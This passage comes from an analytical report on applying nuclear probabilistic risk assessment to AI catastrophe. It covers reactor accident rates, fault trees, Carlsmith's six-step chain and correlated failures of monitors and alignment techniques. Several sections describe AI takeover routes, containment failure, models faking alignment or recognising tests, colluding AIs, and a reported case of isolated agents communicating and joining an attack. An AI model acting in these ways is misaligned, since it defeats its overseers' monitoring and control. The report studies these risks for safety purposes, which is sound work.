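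The electricity industry's reply to the Lewis review fits the accident record less well. Published three months after Three Mile Island, it lowered the median to about 4 core melts per million reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 American reactor-years is 2 percent, and the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years worldwide is about one in 12,000. In 1980, NRC staff looked at newer failure data, in which pumps driven by steam turbines failed 10 to 100 times as often as the study had assumed. They thought their best estimate of core melts might roughly triple, to 150 per million reactor-years, which happens to match the worldwide record of three accidents in 20,000.

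### What statisticians have made of it

Several researchers have estimated accident rates from the accident record alone. In *Global Risk of Radioactive Fallout After Major Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012) counted four meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one in 3,625 reactor-years, which they rounded to one in 5,000. At that rate, with about 440 reactors running, a major accident would happen about every 11 years. If Fukushima is counted as one accident, the rate is one in 7,250 reactor-years, or one accident about every 16 years.

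Because there have been few meltdowns, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected many smaller accidents and ranked them by cost. They estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, and of one at least as costly as Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years. This method uses far more data than counting meltdowns, but an expensive accident need not damage a core, so their figures can't be compared directly with core damage rates. Their estimates for the largest accidents also assume that a pattern seen in small accidents holds for very large ones.

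Critics of such estimates usually reply that old accidents are weak evidence about today's reactors. Owners retrained their operators after Three Mile Island, nobody builds Chernobyl's design any more, and plants have added portable pumps and generators since Fukushima. Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate of costly accidents fell substantially after Chernobyl, but they had too little data to measure any improvement since Fukushima.

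The meltdowns themselves are weaker evidence of learning. The first two came in roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years and the third in the next 16,000. Even if the rate had never changed, there would be about a 10 percent chance of at least two of the three falling in the first fifth of the record. Dividing the record just after Chernobyl also makes the improvement look bigger.

Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, compared the low accident frequencies in industry risk assessments with the historical record. He concluded that the record ruled those frequencies out, and that no reasonable allowance for differences in safety between countries or changes over time, including those from learning, altered this. His argument is strong against the claim that the world's reactors as a group have been that safe, but weaker against a claim about a new design that has hardly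 run, because the record contains almost nothing about it.

Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible, at 90 percent confidence, with any constant rate between about 40 and 390 per million reactor-years. This rules out an average of one per million for the reactors that have operated, but is consistent with both the 1975 estimate and one six times higher. The record also can't confirm a very low rate for the next generation of reactors. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a new design melts its core less than once in a million reactor-years would take about 3 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 6,800 years for a fleet of 440 reactors.

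## How have event trees and fault trees been built for AI catastrophe?

Reactor analysts can compare their estimates with decades of accidents and equipment failures, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. Four models built since 2016 deal with this in different ways. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree without numbers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six of his own probability estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) reworks PRA as a search for the hazards of a particular AI system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, for estimating the harm from AI in a year.

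| Model | Outcome | Structure | Source of the numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | A superintelligent AI causes a global catastrophe | Fault tree | None | A map of causes and countermeasures |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | Chain of six steps | One person's judgment | A single probability |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Any serious harm to society from an AI system | Many pathways, traced in both directions | Assessors' judgment and test results | Bands of likelihood and severity |
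| Murray and colleagues | A year's harm from one kind of event | Frequency, chain of steps, damage | Past data and expert estimates | A range of possible harm |

### Six conditions for a superintelligence catastrophe

The top event in Barrett and Baum's tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, meaning an AI much more intelligent than humans in every respect. The tree covers one route to this, in which people build a "seed" AI that designs a better version of itself, and each new version does the same until one is powerful enough to take control from humanity. In this model, an AI can take control without causing a catastrophe.

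An AND gate at the top joins two events: a superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world, and it acts unsafely. Each event has its own AND gate with three conditions below it, so a catastrophe requires all six:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, meaning that nothing stops the AI from gaining decisive power.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
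- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

Lower down, OR gates list the alternatives. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or be a copy of a human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model, so an AND gate joins these steps. Several OR gates also have a branch for "other" possibilities, which reactor PRAs lack.

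Barrett and Baum wanted the tree to help people compare ways of reducing the risk. They therefore added decision nodes, which are boxes for choices that people can make, and drew arrows from each one to the events it could influence. The choices are:

- setting up boards to review risky research;
- encouraging research on safety;
- enhancing human abilities;
- confining the AI;
- using some AIs to restrain others.

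The gates show where such measures would help most. A measure that halves the probability of any one of the six conditions without affecting the others halves the probability of catastrophe. Under an OR gate, the effect depends on the other branches. If a seed AI has a 40 percent chance of coming from a new design and a 5 percent chance of coming from a copied brain, banning brain copying lowers the overall chance of a seed AI only slightly.

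A measure's effect can also vary by branch. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards might work better against projects that need a large, dedicated team than against an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. Enhanced humans might keep up with an AI that improves slowly, but not with one that improves too fast for anyone to intervene.

The tree has no probabilities because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They were unsure even about some of the gates. People could try to make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, during that process, or both, and nobody knows whether one kind of effort would be enough. Suppose each kind has a 0.1 probability of failing, independently of the other. The probability of ending up with unsafe goals is then 0.01 if either kind is enough, because both would have to fail, and 0.19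 if both are necessary, because either failure would leave the goals unsafe. Barrett and Baum label this gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability, much as an analyst could have weighted the two models of control rod failure.

They are less clear about containment. They write that it fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* the superintelligence escapes, but then say that the AI gains decisive power if it improves itself *and* escapes. With the same probabilities of 0.1, the first reading gives a probability 19 times as high as the second.

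The six conditions also depend on one another. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that a seed AI built early would be easier to contain, because less powerful computers would slow its improvement. But people would also have had less time to learn how to give it safe goals. Delaying the seed AI could therefore make one condition less likely and another more likely. An analyst comparing delay with other measures would have to estimate both effects.

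### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith puts less emphasis than some earlier writers on AIs that rapidly improve themselves or on a single actor taking over the world. His chain concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, political and military strategy, engineering and persuasion among these tasks. The chain ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

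| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 0.65 | 0.650 |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 0.520 |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| Some systems in use seek power in this way and do enormous damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
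| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

The result is about 5 percent. Carlsmith argues at length for each of the six probabilities, but they are his own judgments, and he doesn't use fault trees to derive them.

He deals with dependence by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps. This is correct, but it makes the later steps hard to judge. The 0.40 for the fifth step applies to a world in which AI systems have already done enormous damage. The step is less likely because governments in that world would probably be trying hard to stop them, but more likely because existing precautions would already have failed.

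Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Modest increases at several steps are enough to double the estimate. If each of the first five probabilities were about 15 percent higher, so that 0.40 became 0.46 and 0.65 became 0.75, the product would be 10 percent.

Reviewers of his report disagreed much more than that. Although they had all read the same argument, divided into the same steps, their own estimates ranged from far below 1 percent to more than 50 percent.

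Choosing the steps also takes judgment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* covers claims closely related to Carlsmith's but lists as a separate precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith also notes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways, which his 5 percent estimate excludes.

### Searching a system for hazards

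Barrett and Baum, like Carlsmith, began with one kind of catastrophe, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues began with an AI system and asked what harm it could do. They provide a workbook that developers, outside evaluators or regulators can fill in.

An assessor examines four groups of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do), and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor considers each aspect alone and in combination with others. The assessor also considers the hazards of both competence and incompetence, as Jackson and colleagues explain. For example, a system could help a poisoner because it knows a lot of chemistry, or give a student dangerous advice because it knows too little.

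The assessor then traces pathways forward from an aspect of the system to the harms that could follow, as in an event tree, and backward from a harm to the aspects that could make it possible, as in a fault tree. The assessor also considers what could make the harm spread or grow, such as people deliberately exploiting the system.

Rasmussen's team could divide a cooling system into pumps and valves, then look up how often each fails. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that nobody can do this with a modern AI system, because its behaviour doesn't come from separate parts with known failure rates. They compare the problem to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Assessors therefore have to combine test results with reasoning about what the system might do outside the tests.

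Because there is so little data, assessors give ranges instead of exact probabilities. Each band of likelihood or severity covers roughly a factor of ten or more, and the severity scale runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto's group suggests this formula for likelihood:

**P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)**

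Multiplying bands produces a wider band. If each of the three probabilities is between 0.01 and 0.1, their product can be anywhere from one in a million to one in 1,000. An analyst could instead treat each band as the 90 percent range of a log-normal distribution. If the errors are independent, the rule that Rasmussen's team used for combining error factors then gives a narrower 90 percent range, from about 4 in a million to 2 in 10,000. But that range is too narrow if an assessor who underestimates one of the probabilities tends to underestimate the others too.

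The workbook combines the ratings into a report card and records the evidence and assumptions behind them. It doesn't produce a probability of catastrophe like Carlsmith's, because it covers many kinds and degrees of harm. Murray and colleagues call the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

### Putting a price on cyberattacks

AI companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what an AI can do. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk, and that how much harm it causes also depends on who uses it and against whom. Their method has six steps:

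1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that people can estimate.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI can do, such as its score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems.
5. Estimate how the quantities would change if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of possible harm.

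Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, they calculate

**yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success**

The first two numbers multiply to give a frequency, so this is the reactor sequence formula with damage added at the end.

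In one scenario, criminals lock the data of small and medium-sized firms and demand a ransom. Without useful AI, the analysts assume 10 groups of criminals, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4 percent chance of success and $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000 per attack. Ransoms add only about $165,000 per attack on average, because the analysts assume that 70 percent of victims pay nothing.

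The analysts could partly check this baseline against outside figures. Under this baseline, each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs. If all the ransomware criminals in the analysts' rough count earned that much, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. One firm that tracks such payments put the 2024 total at $813 million. The match is encouraging, but it tests only ransom income. The estimate of recovery costs, which make up most of the loss, could still be wrong.

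### A better AI helps at several stages

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divide it into stages, using a standard catalogue of 14 kinds of attacker activity. An attack succeeds only if it gets through every stage in the scenario. They considered using attack trees, which resemble fault trees with the attacker's goal at the top. They decided against it because one computer network could not represent all possible targets, data on particular networks were sparse, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

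The analysts handle dependence between stages in two ways. First, the probability of each stage is conditional on success at the stage before it. Second, it also depends on the AI's benchmark score. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for success at each stage, and B for the score:

**P(attack succeeds | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × …**

The score acts as a shared cause, because a better AI can help at several stages. If it raised the chance of success at each of five stages from 60 to 70 percent, the chance of getting through all five would more than double, from 8 to 17 percent.

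Where any one of several techniques is enough to get through a stage, the analysts assume that the techniques are independent:

**P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)**

If two techniques each work half the time and are treated as independent, the calculated chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent. The correct figure is 50 percent if well-defended targets stop both techniques and badly defended targets stop neither.

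The analysts used two benchmarks with 40 tasks each. One contains competition puzzles, ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved them. The other contains real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The analysts chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to assume that attackers had an AI that could solve it, then to estimate either one quantity in the loss formula or the attackers' chance of getting through one stage.

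Some of these questions have little to do with the tasks. For example, the analysts used the puzzles to predict the size of ransoms, though they acknowledged that neither benchmark is likely to be closely related to ransoms. They also assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities without safeguards stopping them, and did not model how defenders might respond.

### Nine experts and five invented ones

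Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one scenario, ransom attacks on smaller firms, which has ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty. The analysts didn't ask about stages where attackers already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.

For each estimate, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, the chance that the true value lay between those two, and a best guess. The experts then discussed their numbers and reasons in an online workshop before making final estimates. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but NUREG-1150's panels avoided discussing their probabilities so that members would not sway one another.

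The experts found it hard to estimate the values. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark, regardless of difficulty. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about these grew as the tasks got harder.

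For the other eight scenarios, the analysts used five experts simulated by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a different professional background. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The analysts also ran the simulated experts on the smaller-firm ransom scenario to compare them with the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as attackers or damage were up to 70 percent lower.

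Those gaps multiply, so if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 percent lower, the yearly loss would be about 37 times lower. The human experts, however, expected AI to increase losses much more than the simulated experts did, possibly by more than a factor of ten. The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five came from the same language model and probably share its mistakes.

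### What the simulation gives

The analysts combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run selects one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's distributions. This preserves the link between estimates by the same person, just as a simulation of identical valves should use one failure rate for all of them in each run.

For ransom attacks on smaller firms, 100,000 runs with the simulated experts gave these yearly losses:

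| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the best in October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely loss nearly doubles with the better AI, but the two ranges overlap almost completely. In the first row, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, compared with 25 times for the Reactor Safety Study's error factor of 5.

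The $103 million is not comparable with the baseline of $102 million. The baseline is a product of best estimates, while the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, and multiplying the most likely value of each input does not necessarily give the most likely value of the product. Murray and colleagues instead compare average losses. AI as good as the best in October 2025 raised these in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in email fraud by amateurs. AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks raised them further. No single quantity in the loss formula explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

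In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransom attacks on large firms, the better AI of October 2025 appeared to *lower* the average loss. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other reason was statistical. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the analysts used a distribution with lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b, whose mean is

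**mean = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6**

The average loss could fall even where the simulated experts expected AI to make no difference, because they often gave narrower ranges than the baseline. For example, if the baseline has 10 as the most likely number of attackers, with a range from 5 to 100, the mean is about 24. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 5–20, the mean falls to about 11.

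The analysts call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also don't add the nine scenarios together to estimate all losses from cyberattacks, because each scenario is narrow and many kinds of attack are missing. Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover biological weapons and loss of control too, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks, which happen often enough to provide a baseline.

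### What the European Union asks for

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to model and estimate systemic risks. The Code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. According to Jackson and colleagues, the modelling requirement is in Measure 3.3. The requirement applies to providers of the most advanced models, who have extra duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act.

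The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. American reactor owners have much more detailed guidance, because the NRC endorses particular standards for a PRA and for its peer review. A company that signs the Code has no equivalent standard for deciding whether to draw a fault tree, rate hazards in bands or simulate losses.

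Touzet and colleagues propose one way to make such a requirement more definite. Regulators would require developers to model their systems' risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a preset limit before allowing a system into use. Murray and colleagues give an example of such a limit from American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

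## Which lessons from reactors hold for AI risk chains?

Jackson and colleagues call classical PRA a poor fit for AI unless it is adapted significantly, because it assumes that analysts can identify in advance the ways a system can fail. Engineers can mostly do that for a cooling system. A language model may be given almost any task, it is hard to tell why it gave an answer by inspecting it, and its mistakes can look like correct answers. The workshop behind their report left four technical problems open: how to structure a risk model, how much of the possible harm it has to cover, how to get probabilities from people, and how to check the results.

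Wisakanto and colleagues, who are adapting PRA, agree that AI differs from reactors in these ways. They reply that the method has always helped people reason about accidents with few precedents, and that when assessors can't determine exact probabilities, they can use rough bands and write down every assumption. For dangers nobody has foreseen, they suggest leaving an ample margin. Written assumptions would answer one of the main complaints about the Reactor Safety Study, that nobody could follow its calculations, but they would not by themselves give readers a reason to believe the inputs.

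### Steps that nobody has watched

A reactor owner can test a valve every month, and Rasmussen's team could look up how often similar valves had failed in other industries. Most steps in an AI risk chain have no such record, so the author has to estimate their probabilities by judgment. Lewis and colleagues accepted judgment in place of data only from people with enough experience of the system to give a credible probability.

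The four-step chain in the first section begins with a very dangerous AI system and ends in catastrophe. Some of the experience that Lewis's group asked for exists for the first two steps, but none exists for the last two. AI researchers have watched capabilities grow for years and can compare old forecasts with what happened, so they have some basis for judging when such a system might arrive. Safety testers have seen today's systems act against instructions, though those systems are weaker than the one in the chain. Nobody has seen people fail to stop such a system, or a catastrophe follow.

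Workshop participants thought useful estimates had to come from people who understand both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is changing it, and such people are rare. Some suggested skilled general forecasters as a partial substitute, but nobody knows whether they can judge questions such as how much a particular AI capability helps with one stage of a cyberattack. Jackson and colleagues think estimates rely heavily on experts partly because benchmarks measure what an AI can do but not the harm that would follow.

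Numerical estimates may still be worth giving, because governments and companies have to make decisions about AI now, and a rough estimate may be better than an unstated one. Lewis's group allowed the method even without good data or experience, provided nothing better was available and analysts properly qualified the results. An author can qualify the product of a risk chain by presenting it as a personal opinion with a wide range.

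An upper bound on a chain's probability is often easier to defend than a point estimate. Suppose an author feels able to judge only the first two steps and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The whole chain then has a probability of at most 0.1, whatever the later steps are, because multiplying by another probability can't raise the product.

Experiments can supply data for some steps. In an uplift study, researchers give novices access to an AI system and measure how much better they do at a task such as hacking. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a risk model's estimate for the same step. Such experiments are about the closest AI equivalent to testing a reactor valve, but they work only for steps that researchers can stage safely.

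### Three safeguards that fail together

Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards. It trains its AI system to behave well, tests the system before release, and has another AI monitor it in use. Each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time on average. If the failures were independent, all three would fail with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

But all three safeguards may depend on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that alignment is easy. Each safeguard fails 1 percent of the time if alignment is easy and 91 percent of the time if it is hard. Within each case, the failures are independent.

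| Alignment is | Probability | Each safeguard fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.754 |
| Average over both | | 0.10 | 0.075 |

The correct answer is about 7.5 percent, 75 times the result of multiplying the averages. The two differ because, as with two valves that share an unknown failure rate, a failure of one is evidence about the others.

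A chain avoids this error if its steps are properly conditional. Before anything fails, the chance that alignment is hard is 10 percent. Once the first safeguard has failed, that chance rises to

0.1 × 0.91 ÷ 0.1 = 0.91,

so the second safeguard now fails with a probability of

0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.829.

If both have failed, alignment is almost certainly hard, and the third fails with a probability of 0.909. The chain then gives

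0.1 × 0.829 × 0.909 = 0.075.

The 0.829 would be hard to guess directly. To estimate how often the second safeguard fails after the first has failed, a person has to reason back from the first failure to its likely cause, then forward to the next safeguard. They can easily picture today's world with one safeguard broken instead of the kind of world in which that safeguard would break. Someone who adjusts only part of the way, raising the second probability to 0.3 and the third to 0.5, gets 1.5 percent, a fifth of the correct answer.

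It is easier to make the shared condition its own step, as Rasmussen's team did when they put electric power ahead of the systems that need it. The analyst then estimates how likely alignment is to be hard, and how often each safeguard fails if it is. This shows how much the result depends on the chance that alignment is hard, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. If that chance were 20 percent instead of 10, the probability of losing all three safeguards would double to 15 percent.

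An assessor who uses rough bands can still make the error. Multiplying three bands of 1 to 10 percent gives at most 0.1 percent, far below the correct 7.5 percent.

A Bayesian network can handle several shared conditions at once. It is a diagram with arrows from each condition to the events whose probabilities depend on it. A network for the three safeguards needs seven probabilities, one for alignment being hard and two for each safeguard. But the number needed for a safeguard doubles with each yes-or-no condition that affects it, so four conditions require 16 probabilities for that safeguard alone. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

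Measuring how every pair of inputs is related would be laborious, since a model with five inputs has 10 pairs and one with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume that inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. They prefer small models because there are fewer pairs to measure and because extra detail based on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy.

### Do alignment techniques share their weaknesses?

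*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of them are useless. The example with easy and hard alignment falls between these extremes but much closer to the second. Ten safeguards like those in the example would all fail about 3.9 percent of the time, so adding seven to the original three would only halve the risk.

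Dung and Mai assessed seven real techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, to see how much the techniques' weaknesses overlap. Three of the cheapest to use share almost all their weaknesses: training an AI on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger AI. For example, all three could fail if the AI pretends to be aligned during training or if judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

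Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the two techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose deception but fails if the AIs collude. Representation engineering changes the internal activity linked to a behaviour, so it doesn't depend on a judge or on whether AIs collude. According to their analysis, both could still fail if an AI's good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

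The analysis is exploratory and gives no probabilities. Two techniques with the same weakness may still fail in different cases. Its list is most useful for finding shared conditions that should be separate steps in a chain.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers also use AI models to check one another, so it matters whether different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, which usually had more answer options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when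 they came from different companies.

A majority vote therefore helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14 percent of them.

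Statisticians can express the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

**effective number of judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]**

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item.

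As the number of judges, k, grows, the effective number of independent judges approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini. At that level, 1,000 judges would be worth about 2.4 independent ones. Mixing leading models with weaker ones that anyone can download helped, because models from different groups shared fewer errors than models from the same group.

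Part of the overlap comes from the questions, since some have a plausible wrong answer that most models choose. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a comparison of 38 models on ten benchmarks. The remaining agreement was modest, averaging 0.17 among the most similar pairs of models and 0.09 among the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They measured similarity by how much two models' writing shrank when compressed together, since texts with shared patterns compress better.

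The correction makes sense for measuring how similar two models are. But for a developer who wants one model to catch another's mistakes, an error that both make is a shared failure, however tempting the error was.

Some pairs of models seem nearly independent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. A developer would therefore need to measure how correlated two models' errors are on a particular task before relying on one to check the other. None of these tests involved an AI system trying to evade its monitor. They are good evidence against assuming independence, but they don't provide the conditional probability needed for a risk chain.

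Shared errors also weaken the case for using AI models as simulated experts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. Five simulated experts from one model, as in the cyberattack study, are probably equivalent to even fewer. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the estimates of AI risk would come from the same kind of system that is being assessed.

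### One route among many

Because a chain covers only one route to catastrophe, people often call its result a lower bound on the total risk. Workshop participants also described many current AI risk models, which cover only a few scenarios, as giving lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues consider such models useful for finding the main routes or comparing countermeasures, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound on the risk.

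An estimate for one route to catastrophe is a lower bound on the total risk only if it isn't too high. Suppose one route has a true probability of 2 percent and the other routes bring the total to 5 percent. An author who puts the first route at 8 percent has overestimated the total, even without counting the other routes. To get a lower bound, an author has to use a low value at every step. In a chain of five steps, lowering each probability from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the product from 3.1 percent to 0.24 percent.

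AI risk chains are also harder to add up than reactor sequences. The paths through an event tree exclude one another, but chains by different authors may overlap. If criminals steal an AI system and then lose control of it, the catastrophe could count as misuse in one chain and as loss of control in another. If one chain gives 5 percent and another gives 3 percent, the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens is anywhere from 5 to 8 percent, depending on the overlap.

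A very large release of radioactivity from a reactor requires core damage, so reactor analysts could start from that one physical event and search backward for its causes. AI catastrophes have no such event in common. The systematic search that Wisakanto and colleagues propose should find more hazards than starting with the familiar ones, but nobody has an objective test for when the list of hazards is long enough, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have good catalogues of attacks.

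### A system that changes and responds

The Surry reactor's pumps and pipes stayed much the same from year to year, and engineers knew about any replacements. Even so, Rasmussen's team advised against applying its results more than about five years ahead. AI developers often replace their leading models within months, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked.

AI has one advantage over reactors in that a developer can test the same model in thousands of simulated emergencies, whereas nobody can test a reactor design by melting thousands of cores. If a safeguard works in all of 1,000 independent tests, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 0.3 percent of the time under the same conditions. That result applies only to the model tested, so a new model needs its own tests unless the developer has good reason to think it behaves like the old one.

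Test conditions may also differ from real use because the system responds to them. Workshop participants raised the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested, which a pump cannot do. If a model behaves well only in tests, 1,000 successful tests are little evidence of how it will behave in use. The dispute over the bioterrorism tree concerned attackers who adapt to defences. An AI system that could find its way around safeguards would raise the same problem inside the system the engineers are trying to make safe.

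Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption in a risk model and revising the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI or the discovery of a new kind of attack. A fixed yearly review could come too late. They also consider building the responses of attackers and defenders into the model, but this would add many uncertain inputs. Frequent updates to a simple model seem more practical, though workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to make them.

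### Could analysts score AI incidents?

To score reactor precursors, the NRC's analysts need an event tree that leads to core damage, failure probabilities for the remaining safeguards and a steady supply of event reports. Analysts of AI catastrophe have no agreed event tree, few usable probabilities and patchy event reports.

In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a hacking test in July, although they were supposed to be isolated. Many of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

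To score the incident as a precursor to catastrophe, an analyst has to decide what else would have had to go wrong. Suppose the analyst lists three further conditions: the agents pursue a much more harmful goal, they gain the means to achieve it, and nobody stops them in time. The score is one in 1,000 if each condition has a conditional probability of one in 10, and one in a million if each has a probability of one in 100. These scores differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas even the early disputes over reactor precursors typically involved a factor of only about 50. A score for this incident would mostly reflect the analyst's opinion of steps that nobody has observed.

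Analysts could make more progress with a top event less remote than catastrophe, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside organisation. Developers could count how often agents get past each barrier in tests and in use, and investigate the cases in which only one barrier held. This would provide data for one part of the chain. Copies of an AI that monitor one another add little protection if a single cause can affect them all, as with identical generators in a reactor. Copies of an AI can also coordinate with one another.

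Scoring near misses in AI would require much better reports. Jackson and colleagues find that these events are poorly documented. Incident databases often omit which AI capabilities contributed to an incident, and developers may be more willing to publicise successes than failures. Participants in the workshop pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a neutral body that collects reports from people and companies reluctant to report directly to the regulator. They also suggested legal protection for developers who disclose a danger in good faith before they have fixed it.

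### Checking a model without an accident

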